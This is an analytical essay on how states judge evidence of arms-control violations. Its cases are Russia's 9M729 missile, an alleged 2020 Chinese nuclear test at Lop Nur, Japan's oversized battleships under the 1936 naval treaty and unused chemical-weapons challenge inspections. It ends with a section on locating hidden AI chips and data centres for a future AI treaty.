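A senator who doubts an accusation can read the classified evidence for it, but most foreign governments cannot. The evidence that would persuade them is often what the accuser least wants to release. If the United States publishes the time and place of a secret missile launch, the accused state learns that the launch was detected. It may be able to work out whether the source was a satellite, an intercepted message or an engineer at the factory, and block that source before the next launch.

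An ally has good reason not to take the accuser's conclusion on trust, because a mistake would harm it too. If Washington abandons a treaty over a false charge, the missiles the treaty kept out of Europe may return, and European governments may have to host American ones in response. Colin Powell's 2003 presentation on Iraq also showed allies that a confident American briefing can be wrong.

All NATO members eventually endorsed an American charge that Russia had built a banned cruise missile. A more recent charge, that China conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020, has so far won much less support.

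### The missile that Moscow said it could not identify

In July 2014 the State Department found that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range in the banned span of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials had raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. In its public finding, the department did not name the missile or say when or where Russia had tested it.

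Russia replied that it did not know which missile Washington meant. Later American compliance reports list what the United States had told Russia in private, including the names of companies that made the missile and its launcher, the coordinates of the tests, and the steps Russia had taken to disguise them. Russia received more detail than the public did. It already knew these facts, but each disclosure gave its counter-intelligence officers a clue to the source.

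In late 2017 an American official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russian officials then acknowledged that it existed but said its range was within the treaty's limits. This change of story was only weak evidence of a violation, because a habitually secretive government might also deny knowing about a legal missile.

NATO's public position hardened over four years:

| Date | What the allies said together |
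|---|---|
| September 2014 | Russia should ensure full and verifiable compliance |
| December 2017 | A Russian missile system raised serious concerns |
| July 2018 | Without a credible answer from Russia, a violation was "the most plausible assessment" |
| December 2018 | Russia had developed and fielded the 9M729, which violated the treaty |

In their statement of July 2018, the allies relied partly on Russia's failure to explain the missile, which they took as evidence against Russia. By December they had stopped relying on that failure and said outright that the missile was illegal.

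### Two kinds of test and one missile

On 30 November 2018, four days before NATO's final statement, the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, publicly explained how Russia had broken the treaty. His explanation depends on an exception in the treaty. The treaty did not restrict ship- and air-launched cruise missiles, and it let both sides test them on land, at any range, from a fixed launcher used only for testing. A ground-launched missile could also be flown from a mobile launcher, provided it could not reach 500 kilometres.

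According to Coats, Russia used both permissions for the same missile:

- It first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as it could legally do with a naval missile.
- It then flew the 9M729 less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, as it could legally do with a short-range army missile.
- The first tests showed that the missile could fly the banned distance, and the second that it worked from a truck. Together they gave Russia a mobile missile of the banned range without a single flight that looked illegal on its own.

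The argument depends on the missile being the same in both sets of tests. If Russia had flown a naval missile from the fixed launcher and a different, shorter-range one from the truck, it would have complied. Coats acknowledged that Russia was developing permitted cruise missiles at the same time and testing them at the same site, and he thought Moscow had expected them to provide cover. The innocent explanation was therefore realistic. Coats did not say how American analysts knew the missile was the same, so outsiders could follow his reasoning but not check its most important premise.

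### What NATO's agreement was worth as evidence

The joint statement by NATO's 29 members did not amount to 29 separate findings, since many of them may have relied on the same American briefing. In November 2018 the Dutch government told parliament that information from its own intelligence services confirmed the violation. Most other allies endorsed the finding without saying publicly whether they had their own evidence. An outsider could therefore count at least two sources, though Dutch and American intelligence may have overlapped.

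The allies' agreement that Russia had broken the treaty was more informative because it went against their interests. Most European governments wanted to keep the treaty, and agreeing gave Washington a reason to leave it. But President Trump had announced in October that the United States would withdraw, so by December some allies may have signed mainly to avoid a public split. The July statement is better evidence of what they believed, because it came before Trump's announcement and called a violation the most plausible explanation.

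States outside the alliance were harder to convince. In December 2018 Russia asked the United Nations General Assembly to support preserving the treaty. The assembly rejected the resolution by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. The abstentions show how many governments preferred not to take sides, though the vote did not decide whether the missile broke the treaty.

### Why a display could not settle the range

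On 23 January 2019 Russia's defence ministry invited foreign military attachés and journalists to an exhibition hall outside Moscow and showed them a launcher and the sealed tube that holds a 9M729 missile. A general said the missile could fly at most 480 kilometres, 10 less than the older missile it was based on, because it carried a heavier warhead. The United States and several of its main allies stayed away.

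The visitors could test little at the display. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. To estimate this, an engineer would need to know the missile's weight, how much fuel it holds and how fast it burns that fuel, none of which is visible from outside a tube. Russia said the new tube was longer than the old one because of the warhead, but a longer missile may also have room for more fuel.

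A demonstration flight would not have settled the matter either, because an operator can fly a long-range missile a short distance. Even repeated flights of 400 kilometres would not have shown that the missile was unable to fly 600 kilometres, a range that would have violated the treaty. To show compliance, Russia would have had to let inspectors examine the fuel tank and engine of a missile the inspectors chose. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missiles instead, and left the treaty in August 2019.

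The war in Ukraine may have produced better evidence of the missile's range. In October 2025 the Ukrainian foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at his country, and Ukrainian officials said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Photographs of wreckage from a strike near Lviv appeared to show the missile's designation. Lviv is more than 500 kilometres from the nearest Russian territory, so if the wreckage is genuine and the launcher was in Russia, the missile exceeded the old limit. Ukraine is not a neutral source, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019. But extending its maximum range from 480 kilometres to 1,200 would take a substantial redesign, so the wreckage supports the original charge.

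### A small tremor in western China

DiNanno (2026), the US State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused China of holding a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He was addressing the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the day after New START expired (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said the Chinese army had disguised the explosion and that China had also been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT, but he gave no supporting data in the speech.

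When the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test, it was directly accusing China for the first time of violating its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). Earlier compliance reports had only expressed concern. Neither country has ratified the treaty, which is not yet in force. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the charge "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

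On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nur test site, about 720 kilometres away. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he had seen "additional data" and that he said there was very little possibility the event was anything but a single explosion. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that he would not say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

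The CTBTO, which monitors the test ban through a worldwide network of seismic and other stations, was more cautious. Its head, Robert Floyd, said in a statement that the network detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at the time in question (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller, so Floyd said its data could not establish their cause with confidence.

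Eleven days earlier, Floyd had said that the network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Osugi's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) says it is unclear why he mentioned the two events only later. But the statements are compatible, because a network can record a tremor without the data showing whether a test caused it.

NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, did its own analysis and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Explosions push outward in every direction and mostly produce compressional waves, while earthquakes involve rock sliding along a fault and usually produce strong shear waves too. NORSAR found strong compressional waves, which fitted an explosion, but small earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded them.

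The signal also shows that the event was small. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated it at 3 to 15 tons if it was an ordinary buried explosion. As a rough check, at magnitude 2.75 the formula for the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk gives about 5 tons and the one for the American site in Nevada gives about 36, although both were designed for much larger explosions. Miners can easily set off several tons of chemical explosive, so the size alone does not suggest a nuclear test.

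### How a cavity muffles an explosion

The American case therefore depends on decoupling, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and melts the rock around it, and the shock passes efficiently into the ground. In a cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so its pressure on them is lower. If the cavity is large enough, the walls flex and spring back without breaking, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves.

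How much the signal shrinks depends on the cavity and the rock around it. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report in which the best result on record, in a salt dome, was a factor of 70, and the expected factor in harder rock was 20 to 40. Long, tunnel-like cavities do less well. In Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, chemical explosions in such cavities are reduced by a factor of about 5 to 10. Multiplying NORSAR's estimate by these factors gives very different explosions:

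| Where the explosion took place | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield if the signal looks like 3 to 15 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Packed into rock | None | 3 to 15 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 150 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 60 to 600 tons |
| Large cavity in salt, best result on record | 70 times | 210 to 1,050 tons |

Even the geology is in dispute. Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* describes the site as well suited to decoupling (muffling a blast by setting it off in a cavity) because it is in a salt lake. Liang notes that China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, where a cavity muffles less.

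SWP, a German research institute, thinks the claim deserves to be taken seriously, although it calls the evidence inconclusive. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (SWP, 2026) assumes that China hid the explosion in a cavity, so it multiplies an estimated yield of 10 tons by 20 to 40 and gets 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a large yield points to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This is close to circular, because the larger yield depends on the cavity, and nobody outside the American government has shown evidence that China used one. Without a cavity, the same signal means a yield of about 10 tons, which doesn't require a nuclear explosion.

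SWP also thinks a collapse explains the 12-second gap between the two events, since the roof of a cavity may fall in after an explosion and produce a second signal. But a roof can only collapse where the explosion was, and the coordinates CTBTO published for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. The coordinates may be wrong, since such weak tremors are hard to locate, and NORSAR thought the location very uncertain. But if the coordinates could be off by 60 kilometres, they are also poor evidence that anything happened at the test site, which the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts more than 100 kilometres from both published locations. To support both the collapse and the test-site location, Washington would need better data than anyone has published.

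### What satellites and independent laboratories added

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite photographs of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is only weak evidence against a test, because they had two photographs of one part of a very large site, and a muffled explosion might leave no mark on the surface.

Digging the cavity should be easier to detect than setting off an explosion in it. By Kitov's figures, a 1,000-ton explosion needs a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres. The required volume is proportional to the yield, so 400 tons would need a radius of about 15 metres in similar conditions. Workers would have to remove about 13,000 cubic metres of rock and put it somewhere. A series of photographs from earlier years might show the pile, but workers could have dug the cavity long before March 2020 or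 mixed the rock with the spoil from other tunnels.

SWP reports that satellite images from 2020 to 2024 show new roads, power lines, boreholes and tunnels at Lop Nur. The United States and Russia have done similar work at their own test sites, where they can also conduct permitted experiments. The likelihood ratio for construction as evidence of a secret test is therefore not far above 1. The construction shows that China could have held a secret test, but it is only weak evidence that China did.

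Seismologists outside government could do more because they had data from the day itself. Kitov reprocessed the test-ban network's recordings from 21 to 23 June, comparing each faint signal with those of earlier, known events nearby. He did not know the exact time of the alleged test. He found 30 small events in a region of more than half a million square kilometres, 12 of them on 22 June. Most happened in places with a history of such activity, and 20 of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. universal time, which suggested mining and other industry. He identified none of them as a nuclear test, though an analyst would still have to review the computer-generated list.

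The region has about ten small seismic events a day, so it is no surprise that one occurred on the date the Americans gave. A tremor at the test site itself would be much less likely to happen by chance, so the uncertainty about location matters a great deal.

NORSAR, CTBTO and the American government could each interpret the recording from the station in Kazakhstan, which guards against a careless or dishonest reading. But their analyses would all rely on the same weak recording, so they would not add separate evidence. No public evidence about 22 June 2020 compares with the separate weather, livestock and autopsy evidence from Sverdlovsk. Radioactive gas or particles would be much stronger evidence of a nuclear explosion, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any. A well-sealed cavity might have held them in, although Kitov thinks gas is likely to escape through cracks in hard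 rock.

### Why the Russian case persuaded more governments

Outsiders had more independent data on the Chinese explosion than on the Russian missile. A cruise missile flying over a test range leaves no record at foreign seismic stations, and no laboratory could check Coats's claim that the two sets of tests used the same missile. Yet the accusation against Russia won more support, so access to public data cannot fully explain why some accusations win more support than others.

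One difference is that allies had almost five years to question the Americans privately about the 9M729, and at least one had its own intelligence. In the Chinese case, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, found in February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. Washington may have briefed allies in secret, but none is known to have vouched for the evidence publicly. Secrecy may not be the only obstacle to public support, since a former official told CNN, in an article carried by KRDO, that the information about the test had been declassified.

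PISM also recalls that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. Seismologists could correct that error because they had their own recordings. If the American case against China depends on an intercepted message or a human source, outsiders cannot catch a similar mistake.

Public data can also weaken an accusation. Washington could disclose the tremor without revealing much about its own methods, because other governments could already obtain recordings from the test-ban network. But once Yeaw had given a time and a magnitude, specialists could see how weak the signal was. Coats, by contrast, had published an argument without the measurements behind it, so sceptics could refuse to believe him but had no numbers to dispute.

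The accuser's motive affects how far others should trust evidence they cannot see. The Obama administration made the finding against Russia when it wanted further nuclear cuts, so a false charge would have hurt its own policy. Its critics in Congress complained that it had been too slow to accuse Moscow. The Trump administration, which was much less attached to the treaty, later reached the same conclusion. A political motive is a less likely explanation when two administrations with different aims make the same charge.

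DiNanno, by contrast, accused China in support of a policy already announced, Trump's instruction of October 2025 to test American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He did so while Washington was arguing that any successor to New START must include China. The timing makes China's claim of a pretext plausible, but it doesn't show that the charge is false. Suspicions about Lop Nur had appeared in American reports since 2019, and PISM notes that members of Congress with access to the intelligence had not disputed the assessments made under President Biden. China also has a reason to test. With only 45 known tests to America's 1,054, it would learn more from each new one. SWP, like Rodgers and Bermudez, concludes from this that America would lose by resuming tests, whatever China did in 2020.

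Governments could also agree on the facts and still disagree about whether they amount to a breach. The United States reads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as banning any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Liang says all the negotiating parties understood it that way, while Rodgers and Bermudez say it contains no agreed definition of what it bans. The INF Treaty was more specific, because it defined the missiles it banned by their range in kilometres.

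A secret Chinese test is possible but unproven on the public evidence. The case against the 9M729 was already stronger in 2018, although outsiders had to take more of it on trust.

### Talks, a tunnel and an exchange of visits

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Washington had been holding quiet talks with Beijing about China's growing arsenal and suspected nuclear tests (Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) says the talks took place alongside international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and that the Americans asked China to answer the accusation. Private talks let the accuser share more evidence than it could publish, and let the accused explain itself without backing down in public. But they do little to convince other governments, which don't learn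 what the Americans showed or how China replied.

On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) adds that the experiment included radioactive tracers. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with the alleged Chinese tests.

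The results may help analysts recognise a muffled explosion once they correct for the difference between the rock in Nevada and at Lop Nur, as they did with Soviet tests. Foreign governments will also want to examine the data themselves. NORSAR and others can test whether the 2020 signal resembles the recordings only if Washington publishes them. Otherwise, foreign governments will again have to take Washington's conclusions on trust.

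Most recently, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported on 6 October, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration was pressing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. Rodgers and Bermudez had suggested something similar for test sites. According to SWP, China and Russia both declined the Biden administration's invitations to Nevada, so Chinese consent would be a real change.

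A visit to Lop Nur is unlikely to settle what happened there in 2020. The radioactive gases from an underground test mostly decay within weeks or months, so six years later inspectors would probably have to find the right cavity and drill into it for longer-lived traces. But if they could place seismometers near the tunnels and record a few explosions of known size, the next magnitude 2.75 tremor would be much easier to interpret, and governments that trust neither Washington nor Beijing could check the recordings for themselves.

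## What can a state do when the evidence falls short of proof?

Washington may never prove what happened at Lop Nur in June 2020, but it still has to decide what to do about it. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND who later headed the American arms control agency, studied this problem before the first nuclear test ban. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating. He developed the argument in a 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001) summarises and updates that essay in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

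Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance that would have existed without the treaty and leaving the cheat worse off than before. Suppose a violation is worth 10 units to a state, and other states have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. If they only restore the balance, the cheat gains nothing when they detect it and 10 when they don't, an average of 1, so cheating still pays. If they also impose a penalty of 5, the average becomes

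0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5

This assumes that the injured states always respond. If the evidence is ambiguous and they have only a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to act, the cheating state is penalised 18 per cent of the time and otherwise keeps its gain, for an average gain of 7.3. Perfect detection would reduce this only to 7, so better sensors are of little use unless they also make a response more likely.

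Iklé was pessimistic about how states would respond to violations. He thought the world public would soon forget one, and that the injured government might not want to risk its other policies over something that had already happened. To make a credible threat, that government would also have to accept higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

He wanted evidence that the public would regard as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts thinks the yellow rain accusation led many American allies to doubt that Washington could provide it. But he adds that governments often find it easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishing anyone. They may also have little at stake. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Koch and colleagues found that in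 three of their four cases, the violator generally cared much more about continuing the violation than the others did about stopping it. By 1927 Britain and France had tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles' limits on Germany's forces.

### How sure does a government need to be?

The necessary certainty depends on the response. Let *p* be the probability that the other state is cheating, *B* the benefit of responding if it is, and *C* the cost of responding if it isn't. A response is better than doing nothing when

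*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a correct response gains 9 and a mistaken one loses 1, a 10 per cent chance of cheating is enough to justify responding. If those numbers are reversed, the government should be 90 per cent sure of cheating before it responds. The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
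| Private questions | A suspicion specific enough to ask about | Some goodwill, and perhaps a clue to an intelligence source |
| Consultative commission | An event or object that the other side can explain | Time, and a complaint on the record |
| Challenge inspection | A particular site and a reason to suspect it | Public embarrassment and less support for the next request |
| Military or technical hedging | A plausible threat | Money, and possibly an arms race |
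| Suspension | A serious breach, if that is the legal ground | Lost inspections and data, and perhaps a matching suspension |
| Withdrawal | Often only a judgment that vital interests are in danger | Lost limits that may be impossible to restore |

The Standing Consultative Commission let American and Soviet officials raise suspicions in private. Roberts quotes an American defense secretary who called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". But the commission could settle matters when the facts were simple, as with the Soviet launchers that were overdue for dismantling in 1976.

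It was less useful when the rule was vague. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt the radio signals its missiles sent back during test flights, except where this impeded verification. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* calls this criterion poorly defined. To explain which encrypted signals it needed, Washington would have had to reveal which ones it could intercept and use. In January 1984 President Reagan included Soviet encryption in his list of violations.

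Hedging means protecting against a possible violation before anyone has established whether it happened. A government can do this without building the forbidden weapon itself. Roberts notes that the United States was not going to respond to Russian violations of the Biological Weapons Convention by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969. It could instead invest in defences such as vaccines and protective equipment, which threaten nobody and would still be useful if the suspicion proved wrong.

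Withdrawing from a treaty is more drastic than suspending it but can require less proof. Under the general law of treaties, a state must allege a "material breach" to suspend a treaty on that ground. Most nuclear treaties let a party leave, after three to six months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In February 2019 the United States suspended the INF Treaty over the 9M729 missile and gave notice of withdrawal at the same time, and Russia promptly suspended the treaty too. If the American accusation had been wrong, the United States would have freed Russia to build a missile that Russia did not have.

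Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and possible responses before they sign a treaty, partly because a known plan helps deter cheating. The negotiators of the 1936 London Naval Treaty did something similar by writing a response into the text.

### Asking Japan about its battleships

The 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Britain, France and the United States accepted the limit, but Japan had left the negotiations, and the earlier treaties that bound it expired at the end of that year. Japan could therefore build ships of any size without breaking an agreement. The three parties protected themselves with an "escalator clause", which let them exceed the limit if an outside power did so.

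In December 1936, Grew reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that foreign naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build a 50,000-ton battleship. The British ambassador had told him in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. An analysis of the Japanese budget suggested that about 130 million yen would go to the new building programme in the next fiscal year, but this total did not show the size of any ship.

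The Japanese navy had also falsified the list of ships in its published budget. It asked parliament for money for two battleships that it described as about 35,000 tons each, and covered the extra cost of the larger ships by requesting three destroyers and a submarine that it never intended to build. An analyst who trusted the list would have counted four small ships too many and underestimated the size of the battleships. Workers laid the keel of the first battleship, the *Yamato*, in November 1937. It eventually displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns.

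On 5 February 1938 the three governments sent Japan similar notes. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized ships (Hansard, 1938). The three would resume their freedom to build unless Japan explicitly assured them that the reports were unfounded.

The reports were only partly right. According to a newspaper article, *Strong Cruisers* (1938), officials in Washington were convinced Japan was building or planning one or two battleships of 43,000 tons, a third less than the true figure. They also expected an unknown number of cruisers resembling Germany's pocket battleships. These cruisers worried American naval experts more, but Japan never built them.

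Japan refused on 12 February to give the assurances, as Eden confirmed in Hansard two days later. It argued that exchanging information would not contribute to fair disarmament without limits on the size of fleets, and that nobody could logically infer from its silence that it was building oversized ships. *Navy Strength* (1938), another press report, adds that Japan considered secrecy about its plans indispensable for a country with a weaker navy. British ministers had used much the same argument against inspection six years earlier. Grew's naval attaché had already doubted in 1936 that Japanese officials would reveal anything about the programme, so the refusal had a low likelihood ratio as evidence of oversized ships.

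The Japanese ambassador in London then asked privately what assurances would be enough. Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, reports the tentative British answer:

- Japan would have to state that it had not built ships outside the treaty limits, was not building any and had no present intention of doing so.
- It would have to give its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn the others before exceeding them.
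- Japan could receive similar information in return. The British government would have to tell Parliament that the assurances were satisfactory, but nobody would need to publish the figures.

These terms would have protected some of Japan's secrecy. But Japan would have had to lie to accept them, since the *Yamato* was already under construction. British officials were not hopeful, and the approach produced no agreement. The officials had also suggested invoking the clause immediately and continuing to talk during the three months before it took effect, so that Japan could not use the talks to stall.

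### Why the three governments did not wait for proof

In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, a telegram that President Roosevelt approved on 8 March, Hull (1938) conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. This was a problem under Article 25 of the treaty, the escalator clause, which applied if an outside power had authorised, built or acquired such a ship. Hull preferred Article 26, under which a party could act if a change of circumstances affected its national security. He thought Japan's refusal to provide information had clearly affected American national security, whatever Japan was building.

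The other governments wanted to use Article 25, and Hull gave way. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he suggested stating that the refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports. The British note published on 1 April followed this approach and treated the reports as "substantially correct". The refusal alone was weak support for this adverse inference.

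The decision was still reasonable because the treaty parties were only releasing themselves from a limit, not accusing Japan of a breach or taking anything from it. If the reports were false, they might waste money on larger ships and provoke Japan into building some too. Japanese naval circles threatened to do so, and *Details Refused*, a press report from February, reports that the notes hardened the attitude of more moderate naval officials. But if the reports were true and the parties did nothing, their new battleships would be inferior for a long time, because the treaty did not count a battleship as over-age until 26 years after completion. If they thought that outcome four times as bad as an unnecessary response, a 20 per cent chance that the reports were true was enough to act on.

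France had the same reports but decided differently. Its representative said that his government could not "ascertain with certainty" that Japan was building such ships, and warned of grave consequences for France if the limit collapsed. France was mainly worried about European navies, and Britain's separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union contained similar limits. France announced that it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded them. More evidence about Japan might not have changed this decision, because a wider naval race would have hurt France whether or not the *Yamato* existed.

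Hull had opposed any new upper limit, but on 30 June the three governments agreed on one of 45,000 tons and left the maximum gun size at 16 inches (Hansard, 1938). The tonnage limit was more than enough to match the ship American officials suspected Japan of building, but 19,000 tons below the one it was actually building.

### An inspection that nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. That state must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may cover unrelated equipment and papers.

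No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which draws on a database of 33 arms agreements, says that members do not request such inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Syria, which Russia protected, fits this explanation. But a patron could not easily stop the inspection itself, because the convention's 41-member Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote against it within 12 hours. Russia's protection would have mattered more afterwards, when the Security Council faced Iklé's problem of how to respond to a detected violation.

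The accuser also risks a lot by requesting an inspection. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a site is making chemical weapons, but the suspected state has several days to clean up and inspectors would have only a 30 per cent chance of finding anything. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to 41 per cent, but other governments are likely to treat the result as an acquittal. The council can also consider charging the accuser for an abusive request. North Korea's response to the IAEA's request for a special inspection in 1993 was another discouraging precedent.

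Members also have less confrontational options. They can ask for clarification through the organisation that runs the convention, which used special teams in Syria to investigate attacks and gaps in the country's declaration. Each year without a challenge inspection probably makes a first request seem more hostile, which gives members another reason not to make one.

An unused inspection right may still discourage cheating. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) treats inspections as affecting both the chance of detecting a violation and its value to the cheating state. A weapons plant that must be kept ready to be emptied within days will be slower and more expensive to run. But the threat of inspection deters cheating only if the state thinks somebody might request one.

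### Letting a rule make the accusation

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers for a future AI treaty. Unusual patterns in computing activity would prompt an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. They favour a permanent international inspectorate, partly because states would find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated. They leave open how sensitive the triggers should be.

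The 1936 naval treaty had a simpler automatic trigger. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not agreed to the lower figure by 1 April 1937. According to *Naval Armament Programmes*, a press report from that June, Japan refused in late March. The trigger depended on whether Japan had agreed, which was public, so nobody needed to know what guns it was making.

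A trigger based on suspicious activity will produce false alarms. Imagine a treaty that covers 1,000 sites, of which five are cheating. Each year the trigger flags 90 per cent of the cheating sites and 5 per cent of the others. That gives about 54 alarms, and only four or five of them are real. If the inspectorate requires two independent warning signs, each with the same error rates, the results change considerably:

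| Rule | Real alarms per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real | Cheating sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warning sign | 4.5 | 50 | 8% | 10% |
| Two independent warning signs | 4 | 2.5 | 62% | 19% |

The stricter rule removes nearly all the false alarms but misses almost twice as many cheats. It would remove fewer false alarms if the two signs shared innocent causes, such as a new production line that increased both power use and deliveries.

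Fifty false alarms would be intolerable if each led to sanctions, but manageable if each led to a request for records, followed by an inspection only if the answer was unsatisfactory. Frequent checks would also make inspections less insulting, because most inspected sites would have no violations. If a state refused a check, however, other governments would have to decide how to respond, which is the decision the trigger was meant to avoid.

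A fixed trigger can also help a state cheat if it knows the threshold. The state could divide its activity among several sites and keep each just below that level. Inspectors could keep the exact threshold secret, but a state could then suspect them of changing it for political reasons. Adding some randomly chosen visits would avoid this problem, because the selection method could be public and a state still could not predict which sites inspectors would visit.

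## Can hidden AI chips and data centers be found the same way?

Inspectors can respond to a warning sign only at a site they know about. A treaty limiting AI would need a list of the places holding the relevant computers, and a state could leave some off, just as it could leave plutonium off a nuclear declaration. Most proposals for catching such omissions are modeled on nuclear accounting, and involve working out how many chips the factories made, tracing where they went, and investigating any shortfall.

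### Why proposals start from chips

A training run, the long computation that produces a large AI model, can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Few firms can make the most advanced of these chips. The American company Nvidia designs the ones most developers want, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply Nvidia with high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Most of the chips end up in large data centres, which draw a lot of power and need cooling equipment that satellites can see.

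*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track chips first and data centres second. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and better techniques for distributed training will let several sites work together as one, so no single site has to be conspicuous. But the chips all come through a narrow supply chain. The report's *Summary* from MIRI, the research institute where both authors worked, adds that many data centres don't train AI.

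In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a treaty would have to verify that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips, separately from verifying how declared sites are used. To check for hidden capacity, they would rely mainly on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and staff interviews, supplemented by satellite images.

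### Counting the chips China makes

A foreign government trying to count China's AI chips would need to add up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. Analysts usually convert the totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same arithmetic speed.

Legal imports are known most accurately. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts purchases from foreign suppliers at a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent range: 395,000 to 570,000). This includes about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed to comply with American export rules. They count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because each is much slower at arithmetic than an H100. The legal total could soon rise sharply. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that a rule adopted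 in January could allow exports of up to a million chips more powerful than the H20.

Most estimates of Chinese production concern Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated Huawei's output at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates 800,000 for 2025. But in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced chips that year. Foreign parts may explain some of this fourfold gap, since many of Huawei's 2025 chips contained processors made by TSMC and memory made in South Korea.

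Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The share could be as high as 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

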